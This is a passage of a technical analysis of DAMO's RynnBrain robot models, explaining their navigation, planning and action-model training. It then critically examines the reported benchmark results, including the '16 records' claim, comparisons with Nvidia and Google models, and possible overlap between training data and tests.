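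The area reward is simpler. It is the share of the model's points that fall inside the correct area, which annotators outlined. If four out of five points fall inside, the reward is 0.8. A point just outside the edge counts as a complete miss. The reward doesn't depend on how much of the area the points cover, so a single point inside it earns the full reward. That point would be enough for a robot that needs somewhere to put a cup, but a robot that has to wipe the whole table would need points that cover it.

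These formulas compare the final answer with the correct one and, as Dang and colleagues write them, ignore the coordinates in the reasoning. If the model had put its box around the wrong pillow but still given the right point, it would have lost no reward. The supervised examples are therefore the only part of CoP's special training that directly teaches the model to mark the right places while it reasons. The formulas also have no term for the frame number, although DAMO added questions to improve the choice of frame. The software may give no reward for a wrong frame, but the description does not include such a rule.

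### Nav: one command for each picture

RynnBrain-Nav follows written directions using ordinary colour pictures from the robot's current viewpoint. After each picture it chooses one of four commands (move 30 centimetres forward, turn 15 degrees left, turn 15 degrees right, or stop). In one example from Dang and colleagues, the robot has to go straight ahead, turn right where a table ends and wait next to some brass chairs. The model's 16 commands are two right turns, eight moves forward, three more right turns, two more moves forward and a stop. Together they turn the robot 75 degrees and move it 3 metres.

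DAMO arranged each route as a dialogue, following an earlier navigation model called StreamVLN. A picture takes the place of the user's message and the command is the reply, after which the next picture arrives:

$$o_0,\ a_0,\ o_1,\ a_1,\ \dots,\ o_n,\ a_n$$

Each $o$ is a picture and each $a$ is the command that follows it, so a single recorded route provides a training example at every step. While the robot is moving, the software can reuse the network's intermediate results for earlier pictures instead of recomputing them. The model can also use those pictures to estimate how much of the route it has covered, which matters for an instruction like "take the second door on the left".

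Long routes use up the context, however. A 10-metre route with two right-angle turns needs about 33 forward moves and 12 turning moves, so the dialogue contains about 45 pictures. DAMO's training limit of 16,384 tokens leaves at most about 360 tokens per picture.

The training routes came from Habitat, a simulator that moves a virtual robot through scans of real buildings. DAMO generated 450,000 video clips from three collections of routes with directions, R2R, R2R-EnvDrop and RxR. The simulator supplied the correct command at every step. These clips cover only 60 buildings, so a model could learn many details of those rooms that don't help it elsewhere. DAMO added 300,000 samples from another collection, ScaleVLN, to make the scenes more varied. It trained the model on the data once, with a learning rate for the language part ten times that of the base training.

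A well-known drawback of learning from perfect routes is that the virtual robot in the recordings never makes a mistake, so the model gets no examples of how to recover from one. In use, the robot might turn 15 degrees too far and face a wall at an angle that no recording contains. The model's next command is then more likely to be wrong too, and the errors build up.

DAMO dealt with this through DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects examples from the model's own runs:

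1. Train the model on the perfect routes.
2. Let it follow directions in the simulator, mistakes included, and record the pictures it gets.
3. Label each of those pictures with the command that would have been correct there.
4. Add the new examples to the old ones, train again, and repeat.

After the extra turn, for instance, the recording shows the wall and the label is a turn back the other way. Labelling this by hand would be tedious, but a simulator tracks the virtual robot's exact position and can compute the way back. Dang and colleagues don't explain how they computed the labels. The shortest route to the destination would sometimes give the wrong label, because the label has to match the directions, which may describe a longer route.

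DAMO collected these runs on R2R, RxR and EnvDrop routes and repeated the process for three rounds, the last of which added little.

### Plan: a dialogue that carries earlier steps forward

The base models already had some training in planning, based on AgiBot World and Open X-Embodiment, two public collections of robot recordings. An in-house model split long tasks into small actions, and annotators checked the result. DAMO then marked objects, areas and affordance points in randomly chosen frames. Each sample contains one request and one reply, with no record of earlier steps.

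Planning from the current picture alone is a problem for long tasks, because the picture doesn't always show what the robot has already done. If a robot puts a key in a drawer and closes it, the drawer looks the same as before. A planner given only this picture might make the robot open the drawer again.

RynnBrain-Plan's special training data consists of multi-turn dialogues. Each turn adds new frames and the planner's next instruction, while all earlier instructions stay in the text. In one of DAMO's prompts, a robot must put the thin pens in a holder, line up the thick ones in the order red, black, blue, and clear any rubbish off the desk. By the time the robot reaches for the blue pen, the dialogue lists the pens it has already moved. Dang and colleagues call this history an "explicit memory buffer", though it is part of the same context as the pictures.

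Every instruction in these dialogues includes coordinates, which always refer to the last frame of the turn. This choice is sensible because the last frame shows the scene as the arm starts to move, but it means the examples never have the model point to something that has gone out of view. The training therefore makes little use of RynnBrain's ability to point into older frames, which DAMO advertised as part of its memory. If the pen holder is behind the robot, Plan would have to rely on its base training.

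Dang and colleagues write that a few hundred samples are enough to give the model robust long-horizon planning. For the robot trials, DAMO collected 100 demonstrations for each of three tabletop tasks: sorting food, tidying a desk and setting out tableware. The low number is believable because a few hundred examples can teach the model a format, in which it reads its own earlier instructions and gives the next one, though they could hardly teach it to recognise pens or find their positions. DAMO's comparison with a version trained on single exchanges suggests that the format makes a large difference. Whether this training is enough for tasks unlike the three in the demonstrations has to be judged from the trials.

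### VLA: from noise to movement

RynnBrain-VLA, which DAMO built on the 2B base model, outputs an action chunk, a series of movement commands for the next few moments. The 2026 review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* explains that a robot typically carries out a whole chunk without reacting to new pictures, or averages overlapping chunks to reduce jitter. With longer chunks, the network runs less often, but the arm is slower to react if an object it is reaching for slides away. Dang and colleagues do not give the length of RynnBrain-VLA's chunks.

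The model produces a chunk through flow matching, a way of turning random numbers into movements in a few steps. *ScaleVLA* (2026), a paper on a far larger model of the same type, sets out the procedure. In training, the software takes a recorded chunk $A$ and a set of random numbers $\epsilon$, called noise, and mixes them:

$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A$$

The number $\tau$ ranges from 0, where the mixture is pure noise, to 1, where it is the recorded movement. The network receives the mixture, $\tau$, the pictures and the instruction, and is trained to predict $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. The loss is the squared error of that prediction.

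For example, if the recorded value of one number in the chunk is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the mixture at $\tau = 0.25$ is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the right prediction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. When the robot is working there is no recorded value, so the software starts from noise and follows the network's predictions. *ScaleVLA* uses four steps, each covering a quarter of the predicted distance. If the network predicts 1.2 every time, the value goes from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In practice the predictions change somewhat from step to step, because many movements are still possible while the mixture is mostly noise.

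Having the network predict the movement directly would be simpler, but can fail when there is more than one good way to move. If the arm reaches around a glass on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half, the prediction with the smallest average squared error goes straight through the glass. With flow matching, some starting noise produces a path around the left and some a path around the right. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) points out that once the inputs, the network and the step method are fixed, the starting noise alone determines the chunk. Two attempts from an identical scene can therefore differ, which is one reason to repeat robot trials many times.

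RynnBrain-VLA has an unusually compact design because the 2B model itself processes the noisy actions, in the same sequence as the words and pictures. DAMO added only three small layers, which convert the noisy actions and the value of $\tau$ into lists of numbers of the length the model uses, and convert its output back into movements. In π0, an influential VLA from Physical Intelligence, the vision-language model instead passes its internal results to an action head, a separate part of the network that produces the movements. *ScaleVLA* also has a separate head, and training changes only that head.

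Following π0, DAMO places the actions last in the sequence. In this kind of network, a token's results depend only on the tokens before it, so the software can process the instruction, the pictures and the arm's state once, store the results, and recompute only the actions at each step from noise to movement.

The prompt uses the base model's conversation format. It contains the starting frame, the planner's instruction, the three current camera pictures and the arm's state, and ends with a question about what action the robot should take. The noisy actions come next, where the written reply would normally begin. DAMO shrinks every picture so that its shorter side is 384 pixels. Four widescreen pictures then come to about 1,000 visual tokens, which helps the model run quickly.

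To collect training data, people remotely controlled a Franka arm through six pick-and-place tasks with three objects. DAMO marked each recording with the location of the target object or the place to put it, in the format that Plan uses. The model then trained for 60,000 steps with 32 samples per step. Dang and colleagues don't say how many recordings there were. With only three objects, the policy must have learned more about going to the marked point than about holding things of different shapes, so it might fail with a wine glass or a bag of rice even if the coordinates were perfect. *RynnBrain 1.1* describes a later version that controls three different robots.

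### One instruction from Plan to VLA

Another of Dang and colleagues' examples is a request to open the fridge and get the drink. The planner outputs three instructions: open the fridge by its handle, pick up the drink, and put it down at a marked spot. The arm recordings don't include opening doors, so we will assume the fridge is already open.

Plan receives the request, its own earlier instruction about the door, and the latest frames. It then outputs an instruction for the robot to pick up the object in the bounding box (851, 358), (890, 601), gripping it at the point (870, 390).

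The software copies the instruction and the frame it refers to into the VLA's prompt. It shrinks the frame to the VLA's input size, but the instruction needs no conversion because its coordinates don't depend on resolution.

VLA then produces the first chunk of movements, which the arm carries out. For the next chunk, the software supplies new camera pictures and an updated arm state, but keeps the same starting frame and coordinates. Once the gripper has lifted the drink, the box no longer shows where the drink is, but it still shows which object the planner selected. That would be hard to tell from the new pictures if the shelf held three identical bottles.

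When the drink is out, Plan runs again and gives the point (330, 890) as the place to put it. The picture from that moment becomes VLA's new starting frame. The system must first detect that the pick-up is over, and Dang and colleagues do not describe how it does this. If it moves on too early, Plan may issue the put-down step while the drink is still in the fridge.

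## Benchmark scores that DAMO reported

Dang and colleagues tested the base models on 28 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Twenty of them, which they call the embodied tests, measure abilities that a robot needs, such as judging distances or finding a handle. The other eight concern ordinary pictures and videos. Outside groups made 14 of the embodied tests, and DAMO made the other six, which are parts of RynnBrain-Bench.

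### What the public tests ask

VSI-Bench uses videos of indoor spaces, with questions such as how many chairs are in a room or how far the sofa is from the door. MMSI and MindCube test whether a model can combine several pictures from different viewpoints into one representation of a place, including things hidden in some of the pictures.

Google introduced ERQA, short for Embodied Reasoning Question Answering, in *Gemini Robotics* (2025). It has 400 multiple-choice questions on topics such as movement paths, the state of objects and the steps of a task. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) describes it as a test of whether an answer would support a robot's decision, not just whether the model recognises objects. RoboSpatial gives the model a single photograph of a home. Some questions ask for points in free space, and others are yes-or-no questions about how objects are arranged or whether something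 would fit.

In RefSpatial-Bench, the model also has to answer with points. According to the *RoboBrain 2.0 Technical Report* (2025), the benchmark has one score for locating things from a spatial description and another for choosing where to place them. In the two grasp tests, Cornell-Grasp and VMRD-Grasp, the model has to give a grasp rectangle.

Among the other tests, EgoTaskQA and QAEgo4D consist of questions about first-person video. The QAEgo4D questions are about things the camera wearer saw earlier, so they come close to testing what DAMO means by memory. EgoTextVQA covers text that appears in first-person videos, and Open-X VQA covers recordings of robots. ShareRobot has separate tests for affordance points and trajectories.

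### RynnBrain-Bench

DAMO built its own benchmark because existing ones, in Dang and colleagues' view, either refer to objects only in words or ask for points in a single picture. RynnBrain-Bench has 12,000 questions about 3,616 indoor video clips. The clips average 160 frames, or 80 seconds if DAMO counted at its usual two frames per second. People checked the answers over several rounds. The benchmark has four parts:

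| Part | What the model has to do | How DAMO scores the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object cognition | Describe an object marked by frame number and coordinates (its colour, material, function and so on), or count objects | OpenAI's GPT-4o gives a mark from 0 to 1 |
| Spatial cognition | Judge sizes, distances and positions, or how the camera has turned | Numbers by how close they are, text by GPT-4o |
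| Grounding | Find a described object and draw a box around it | Right or wrong |
| Pointing | Mark an area, an affordance point or a trajectory | A separate formula for each |

Pointing has three scores, which is why the benchmark counts as six tests.

In grounding and pointing, the model has to name a frame before it gives coordinates. If that frame contains no correct answer, the score is zero however good the coordinates would have been in another frame. The model doesn't have to find the clearest frame, since any frame with a valid answer will do. For grounding, the full rule is:

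$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathcal{G}_t \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \text{IoU}(\mathcal{B}, \mathcal{G}_t) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the frame given in the model's answer, $\mathcal{G}_t$ is the correct box in that frame (empty if there is none) and $\mathcal{B}$ is the model's box. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the correct box is 100 units square and the model's box is the same size but 30 units too far to the right. The overlap is 7,000 square units and the total area is 13,000, so the IoU is 0.54 and the answer counts as correct. With an error of 40 units, the IoU drops to 0.43 and the answer scores zero.

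The affordance formula penalizes misses much less. In a valid frame, the score is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the average distance from the model's points to the nearest correct point. The coordinates must run from 0 to 1, as they do in the CoP rewards, because on a 0 to 1000 scale almost any error would bring the score close to zero. A point that misses by a tenth of the picture's width scores 0.90, and one that misses by half the width still scores 0.61. RynnBrain-8B averaged 90.4 out of 100. It could have got that average by missing by a tenth of the picture's width every time, in which case a robot reaching for a cup handle would nearly always fail. It could also have got it by giving perfect points in about 90 per cent of cases and naming a wrong frame in the rest, and then the robot would nearly always succeed.

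DAMO scores areas as it does in CoP training. For trajectories, it uses the same distance measure as in that training, with 15 evenly spaced points on each path. Dang and colleagues again leave out the constant in the formula that converts the distance into a score.

### Scores on the embodied tests

The scores below are out of 100, except ShareRobot trajectory, which is a distance, so lower is better. The other developers' models in the table are Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2 8B, Google's general model Gemini 3 Pro, and Qwen3-VL-8B, from which DAMO trained RynnBrain-8B.

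| Test | RynnBrain-2B | RynnBrain-8B | RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Cosmos-Reason2 8B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 53.7 | 48.8 |
| MMSI | 34.1 | 39.6 | 39.5 | 29.6 | 31.3 | 49.2 |
| ERQA | 42.3 | 46.8 | 46.3 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 70.5 |
| RoboSpatial | 65.7 | 73.1 | 70.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 56.0 |
| MindCube | 50.1 | 56.6 | 63.4 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 70.8 |
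| EgoTaskQA | 73.9 | 72.5 | 78.9 | 57.8 | 55.7 | 68.4 |
| Open-X VQA | 71.0 | 74.0 | 83.4 | 59.8 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| EgoTextVQA (indoor) | 27.7 | 31.6 | 34.6 | 38.9 | 26.5 | 45.5 |
| QAEgo4D | 43.9 | 43.9 | 47.3 | 44.0 | 46.9 | 42.1 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 52.7 | 59.2 | 59.2 | 53.4 | 33.1 | 65.5 |
| ShareRobot affordance | 43.3 | 44.7 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 37.1 | 26.9 |
| ShareRobot trajectory | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
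| Cornell-Grasp | 20.9 | 26.6 | 33.6 | 21.2 | 18.1 | 33.2 |
| VMRD-Grasp | 13.0 | 14.1 | 14.5 | 7.1 | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| RynnBrain-Object | 70.7 | 71.2 | 73.3 | 41.8 | 37.2 | 44.6 |
| RynnBrain-Spatial | 57.2 | 59.9 | 59.3 | 35.0 | 31.4 | 29.0 |
| RynnBrain-Grounding | 79.1 | 81.6 | 83.9 | 62.8 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| RynnBrain-Area | 54.6 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 30.0 | 37.6 | 61.5 |
| RynnBrain-Affordance | 89.4 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 86.0 |
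| RynnBrain-Trajectory | 66.6 | 64.5 | 66.8 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 72.0 |

RynnBrain-8B scores higher than Qwen3-VL-8B on 18 of the 20 tests, so DAMO's extra training changed the model. The gains average 18 points on DAMO's own tests and 8 points on the 13 outside tests that use a 100-point scale. The largest outside gain is 20.6 points, on MindCube, while the gain on ERQA is only 2 points, or eight of its 400 questions.

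The 8B and 30B models show no gain over their starting models on QAEgo4D, a public test of recalling earlier events. The 8B scores 43.9 against its starting model's 44.0, and the 30B ties at 47.3. This is awkward for DAMO because spatiotemporal memory was the headline feature of the launch, and the training data included QAEgo4D material. The models may have improved mainly at locating things they saw, a skill that RynnBrain-Bench tests but QAEgo4D doesn't.

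On EgoTextVQA, the 8B model's score falls from 38.9 to 31.6, and the 30B model's score falls by a similar amount from 41.3. This is surprising because DAMO trained the models on about a million samples of reading text in first-person video. Most of the questions in those samples came from templates, so the models may have become better at standard questions about text but worse at free-form ones. Dang and colleagues do not discuss the drop.

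The larger models do not always score higher. The 30B beats the 8B on 14 tests, but the 8B is ahead on five, including RoboSpatial, and they tie on RefSpatial-Bench. The 2B is within a point of the 8B on VSI-Bench and beats it on EgoTaskQA and both trajectory tests. The 2B's scores may be the most useful results in the table for developers whose robots carry a small computer.

### Why the grasp scores are so low

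RynnBrain-8B scored 26.6 on Cornell-Grasp and 14.1 on VMRD-Grasp. RoboBrain 2.0, Pelican-VL and Xiaomi's MiMo-Embodied, all robot models with 7 billion parameters, scored between 0 and 2.8. Dang and colleagues say RynnBrain-8B scored well above other models of its size, but Cosmos-Reason2 came within half a point of it on VMRD-Grasp. A score of 14 out of 100 is also too low for a model to be relied on to control a gripper.

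Part of the problem is that the test scores grasps by their overlap with one reference rectangle, so it can reject a grasp that would have worked. *RynnBrain 1.1* explains that there are usually several good ways to hold an object, and that the size of the rectangle depends on the gripper and on the habits of whoever labelled the data.

Although DAMO trained the 8B on about a million grasp samples, its grasp scores were only 5.4 and 7.0 points higher than Qwen3-VL-8B's. The 2B, trained on the same data, scored slightly lower than Qwen3-VL-8B on Cornell-Grasp. These low scores would matter to someone who wanted to send RynnBrain's grasps directly to a gripper, but they matter little for DAMO's own robot arm because RynnBrain-VLA receives an affordance point from the planner, not a rectangle.

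### General pictures and videos

The eight general tests show how well the general samples in the training mixture preserved the models' earlier abilities:

| Test | RynnBrain-2B | RynnBrain-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (diagrams) | 79.4 | 86.3 | 85.7 | 87.0 | 85.0 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 78.2 | 86.5 | 89.6 | 88.3 | 83.7 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 93.0 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.0 |
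| InfoVQA (infographics) | 71.2 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 82.0 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 60.4 | 67.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 73.7 |
| MVBench (video) | 67.3 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| EgoSchema (first-person video) | 64.0 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 66.8 | 70.7 |
| VideoMME (video) | 61.4 | 70.7 | 71.4 | 71.9 | 74.5 |

Dang and colleagues write that RynnBrain maintains the general ability of its base model. This is right on average, as both larger models lose less than a point. But the 30B does worse than its base model on all three video tests, and both models lose about 4 points on RealWorldQA. The RealWorldQA drop is surprising because that test uses photographs of everyday scenes, which are closer than charts to what a robot sees.

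### The claim of 16 records

DAMO claimed 16 records at the launch but seems not to have said which tests it meant. 勃潺 mentions only the kinds of task involved: perceiving surroundings and reasoning about objects, answering first-person questions, spatial reasoning and predicting trajectories. The text of Dang and colleagues' project page doesn't list the tests either.

The 16 benchmarks cannot all be outside embodied tests from the technical report, which includes only 14. DAMO must have counted parts of its own benchmark or tests from somewhere else. Adding the two public navigation tests used for RynnBrain-Nav would make 16, but the base models do not lead on all 14 outside tests.

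The claim is plausible if it is limited to small models. In Dang and colleagues' comparison of models with up to 8 billion parameters, the better of the two small RynnBrain models has the highest score on 17 of the 20 embodied tests. It ties with MiMo-Embodied on ERQA and scores below Qwen3-VL on EgoTextVQA and Cosmos-Reason2 on QAEgo4D. Eleven of the 17 highest scores are on outside tests. DAMO's figure of 16 may come from an earlier version of these results, since the report came out a week after the announcement.

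When larger and proprietary models are included, the best RynnBrain score is the highest on only 10 of the 20 tests, six of them from outside, and ties on one. RynnBrain leads on none of the eight general tests. A "record" on 16 benchmarks would therefore have to mean a record for models of a similar size, but 勃潺's report of the claim doesn't include that qualification.

### Against Cosmos-Reason2

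One of the two competitors DAMO named at the launch was Cosmos-Reason2, an Nvidia vision-language model that reasons about physical scenes. Nvidia meant the model's predecessor, described in *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025), for "physical AI", the company's term for robots and other machines that act in the real world. *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's paper on a later model family, includes results for versions of Cosmos-Reason2 with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

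The February report supports DAMO's claim here. RynnBrain-8B beats Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2 8B on 19 of the 20 embodied tests, all but QAEgo4D, and on six of the eight general ones. Four of the 19 leads are tiny, such as 46.8 against 46.0 on ERQA, a difference of about three questions. But most are wide, and the 2B RynnBrain model also beats the Nvidia model, four times its size, on 17 of the 20 embodied tests.

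DAMO itself ran all 20 embodied tests on Cosmos-Reason2. Nvidia compared the same two 8-billion-parameter models in *Cosmos 3* and got the opposite result on an embodied reasoning test called Cosmos-ER, where Cosmos-Reason2 scored 71.2 and RynnBrain scored 54.9. Each company's model seems to do best on that company's own questions.

### Against Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5

The other competitor was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google released as a preview on 25 September 2025. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes it as a high-level reasoning model for a robot. Like RynnBrain, it takes pictures and text and replies with text that can include coordinates from 0 to 1000. It can also search the web or call a VLA to carry out a step. According to the model card in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google pairs it with a VLA called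 Gemini Robotics 1.5, dividing the work much as DAMO does. Developers use the model through Google's online service, whereas they can download RynnBrain.

The February report has no scores for the Google model, even though DAMO had claimed a week earlier to have beaten it. Those scores appear only in *RynnBrain 1.1*, published in July, which covers five of February's 20 embodied tests for the Google model and adds EmbSpatial, a test of objects' relative positions. It also gives separate scores for the two kinds of RoboSpatial question.

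| Test | RynnBrain-8B | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 71.0 | 45.8 | +25.2 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.2 | 48.5 | +10.7 |
| RoboSpatial, overall | 73.1 | 62.6 | +10.5 |
| RoboSpatial, pointing | 60.1 | 31.1 | +29.0 |
| RoboSpatial, yes or no | 80.0 | 79.3 | +0.7 |
| EmbSpatial | 80.4 | 78.4 | +2.0 |
| MindCube | 56.6 | 54.7 | +1.9 |
| ERQA | 46.8 | 54.8 | −8.0 |

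RynnBrain-8B leads on five of the six tests. On RoboSpatial, nearly all of its advantage comes from marking free space, and the models score about the same on the yes-or-no questions. Without DAMO's training, Qwen3-VL-8B already beat Google's model on VSI-Bench (60.3) and RefSpatial-Bench (53.4), and the training widened those leads. On RoboSpatial and MindCube, Qwen3-VL-8B trailed Google's model, and the training put RynnBrain-8B ahead.

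ERQA is the test that Google's model wins. Google wrote the test, which may favor its own models, but the questions also cover more than distances and points. The larger RynnBrain-30B-A3B does no better, scoring 46.3.

These figures support a claim that RynnBrain is ahead on spatial tests, but they are too few to show that it leads across 16 benchmarks. Liu's more cautious "competitive with" fits them better. The time Google's model spends reasoning before it answers is also adjustable. Byrne and Xia report that its accuracy rises with the time allowed, so its score on any of these tests depends on that setting.

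### The 30B model against larger rivals

DAMO compared its largest model with bigger open models and with proprietary ones that were current around the turn of the year.

| RynnBrain-30B-A3B against | Embodied tests won, of 20 | General tests won, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| RoboBrain 2.0 32B | 18 | 8 |
| Pelican-VL 72B | 19 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 17, and 1 tied | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 | 6 |
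| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 1, and 1 tied |

Pelican-VL is the only 72-billion-parameter model in the comparison and is presumably the rival that DAMO said its 30B model had outperformed. The 30B model did outperform it on the embodied tests, which is a good result for a model with so few active parameters.

Gemini 3 Pro does much better against RynnBrain. It scores higher on ERQA (70.5 to 46.3), MMSI (49.2 to 39.5), MindCube, EgoTextVQA, RefSpatial-Bench and both trajectory tests. It is also slightly better at marking areas on RynnBrain-Area, even though it had no special training for DAMO's frame notation. RynnBrain's clearest leads are on VSI-Bench (74.5 to 48.8), Open-X VQA (83.4 to 56.0) and DAMO's own tests of objects, space and grounding.

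How RynnBrain compares with Gemini 3 Pro also varies with who ran Gemini's tests. Dang and colleagues mark results they reproduced themselves with an asterisk. Four of Gemini 3 Pro's scores on outside embodied tests have no asterisk (MMSI, ERQA, MindCube and RefSpatial-Bench), and RynnBrain-30B-A3B scores lower on all four. RynnBrain scores higher on eight of the ten outside tests for which DAMO ran Gemini 3 Pro itself. Companies tend to publish results on tests where their models do well, which would explain some of this pattern. DAMO may also have got lower scores from Gemini than a team more used to the model would have.

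*RynnBrain 1.1* hints at the second explanation. In July, Gemini 3 Pro's score had risen from 44.6 to 58.4 on RynnBrain-Object, from 29.0 to 38.5 on RynnBrain-Spatial, and from 59.2 to 62.1 on RynnBrain-Grounding. RynnBrain-30B-A3B would still win all three, so the count of 12 would not change, but its lead on RynnBrain-Object would shrink from 29 points to 15.

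## What the benchmark scores can and cannot show

Gemini 3 Pro's scores rose between DAMO's two reports, and DAMO mentions no change to the questions that could explain the rise. Unless Google altered the model in between, something other than the model's ability must have raised the scores. RynnBrain's leads could also be partly due to its training data, the form in which the models had to answer, the settings DAMO chose, or the fact that DAMO wrote some of the tests.

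### Training on a test's relatives

Dang and colleagues trained RynnBrain on datasets closely related to seven of the 14 outside embodied tests. Four of these datasets share a name with a test: EgoTaskQA, QAEgo4D, RefSpatial and ShareRobot, which has two tests. At least two of the people who created VSI-Bench also worked on VSI-590K, a large training set of spatial questions. Dang and colleagues cite the same paper for the Robo2VLM training set and the Open-X VQA test.

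It is normal to train on one part of a dataset and test on another. But Dang and colleagues don't say which parts they used or whether they searched the training data for test questions, so it may contain some.

A model can learn a test's conventions without seeing any of its answers. One example question in the report asks how far a door is from a telephone, measured between their closest points. A model that measures between their centres loses marks even if it judges the layout of the room correctly. Training also teaches a model typical answers. In another example, the longest dimension of a door is 192 centimetres. A model that answers 200 for every door, without using the video, is wrong by 4 per cent. That guess would get full marks on VSI-Bench, which scores numbers by mean relative accuracy, checking each answer against ten tolerances from 50 per cent down to 5 per cent. Running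 RynnBrain without the video would show how much it gains from such guesses, but Dang and colleagues report no such run.

The scores allow a rough check of whether related training data was the main reason for RynnBrain's gains. If it was, the gains should be larger on the tests that have related data in the training set. The table gives average differences in points and omits ShareRobot trajectory because that test's score is a distance.

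| Comparison | Six tests with related training data | Seven other outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-8B minus Qwen3-VL-8B | +8.8 | +7.5 |
| RynnBrain-30B-A3B minus Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | +5.4 | +9.2 |
| RynnBrain-30B-A3B minus Gemini 3 Pro | +13.1 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B minus Gemini 3 Pro | +7.8 | −14.1 |

The first two rows show no consistent advantage for tests with related data. On QAEgo4D, neither model scored higher than its starting model, which would be surprising if it had memorised the answers.

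The third row looks worse for DAMO because RynnBrain beats Gemini 3 Pro only where it had related training. But plain Qwen3-VL shows the same pattern, so RynnBrain seems to have inherited most of it. The Qwen team may have used similar data, or its models may be better at these kinds of questions. Also, three of the four Gemini scores that DAMO did not produce are in the right-hand column, where Gemini does best.

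The division into two groups is imperfect because a dataset can help with a test that has a different name. RynnBrain's largest gain on an outside test was on MindCube, which has no namesake in its training data. But that data includes 800,000 spatial questions from the SenseNova-SI project, and *RynnBrain 1.1* lists a later SenseNova-SI model with a MindCube score of 92.1, the highest in the paper for that test. The SenseNova-SI questions may well resemble MindCube's. Without MindCube, the average gain on tests with no namesake falls from 7.5 to 5.3 points for the 8B model and from 9.2 to 6.6 for the 30B model.

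Results from a competing model give mixed evidence on how much it helps to train on data related to a benchmark. The ACE-Brain Team's *ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter robot model that is also derived from Qwen3-VL-8B. Its developers also trained it on VSI-590K, but it scored only 62.2 on VSI-Bench, 2 points above DAMO's figure for Qwen3-VL-8B and well below RynnBrain-8B's 71.0. They trained it on MindCube data as well, and it scored 86.3 on the MindCube benchmark, while most of the other robot models in the comparison scored around 30.

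The related training data probably helped RynnBrain on some tests, but it does not explain all of the improvement. The EgoTaskQA and Open-X VQA scores deserve the most caution, because the 8B model gained over 14 points on each and its training data includes datasets that share these benchmarks' names or are closely related to them.

### DAMO's own tests

RynnBrain's wider lead over Qwen3-VL-8B on DAMO's six tests recurs against other models:

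| Comparison | Average lead on 13 outside tests | Average lead on DAMO's six |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-8B over Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.1 | 18.0 |
| RynnBrain-8B over Cosmos-Reason2 8B | 10.3 | 18.3 |
| RynnBrain-30B-A3B over GPT-5.2 | 13.7 | 24.3 |
| RynnBrain-30B-A3B over Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 | 13.5 |

RynnBrain leads Gemini 3 Pro by 6.6 points across all 19 tests, almost double its lead when DAMO's own six tests are excluded. Replacing Gemini's three February scores with the higher ones from July cuts RynnBrain's lead on DAMO's tests from 13.5 to 9.1 points.

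RynnBrain has an advantage on this benchmark because it was trained on the same kind of video and annotation. Dang and colleagues don't say whether they excluded homes filmed for the benchmark from the training data. If the same kitchen appears in both, the model could have learned the room's size and contents from training clips.

The instruction for producing a box in RynnBrain-Grounding is also nearly word for word the same as one used in RynnBrain's training. RynnBrain had been trained on that wording many times, but it was new to the rival models.

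Models from other developers can still do well on these tests. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored higher on areas and trajectories. Other laboratories can also run the tests because DAMO released the benchmark. A developer who plans to use DAMO's frame notation can learn something from the scores, but they are poor evidence that RynnBrain understands rooms better than its rivals do.

### Right place, wrong format

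On RynnBrain-Grounding, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the 32-billion-parameter RoboBrain 2.0 both scored 0.0. The RoboBrain result is suspicious because the 7-billion-parameter version scored 18.6. The larger version also scored 54.0 on RefSpatial-Bench, where it had to point at places in a picture, so it can evidently locate things.

Part of the explanation may be a missing detail in the instructions. In the versions printed by Dang and colleagues, the instructions for areas, affordance points and trajectories specify coordinates from 0 to 1000. The grounding instruction specifies a box in DAMO's notation but omits the scale. RynnBrain was trained on this scale, and Qwen3-VL and Gemini already use it. Qwen2.5-VL, from which RoboBrain 2.0 was developed, gives positions in pixels.

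Suppose a model locates the box from the earlier example correctly but gives its corners in pixels, as (320, 180), (640, 540), when the expected answer is (250, 250), (500, 750). The scoring software would treat both sets of coordinates as if they were on the same scale. The two boxes would overlap by 52,200 square units out of a combined 188,000, for an IoU of 0.28. The answer would score zero because the required IoU is 0.5.

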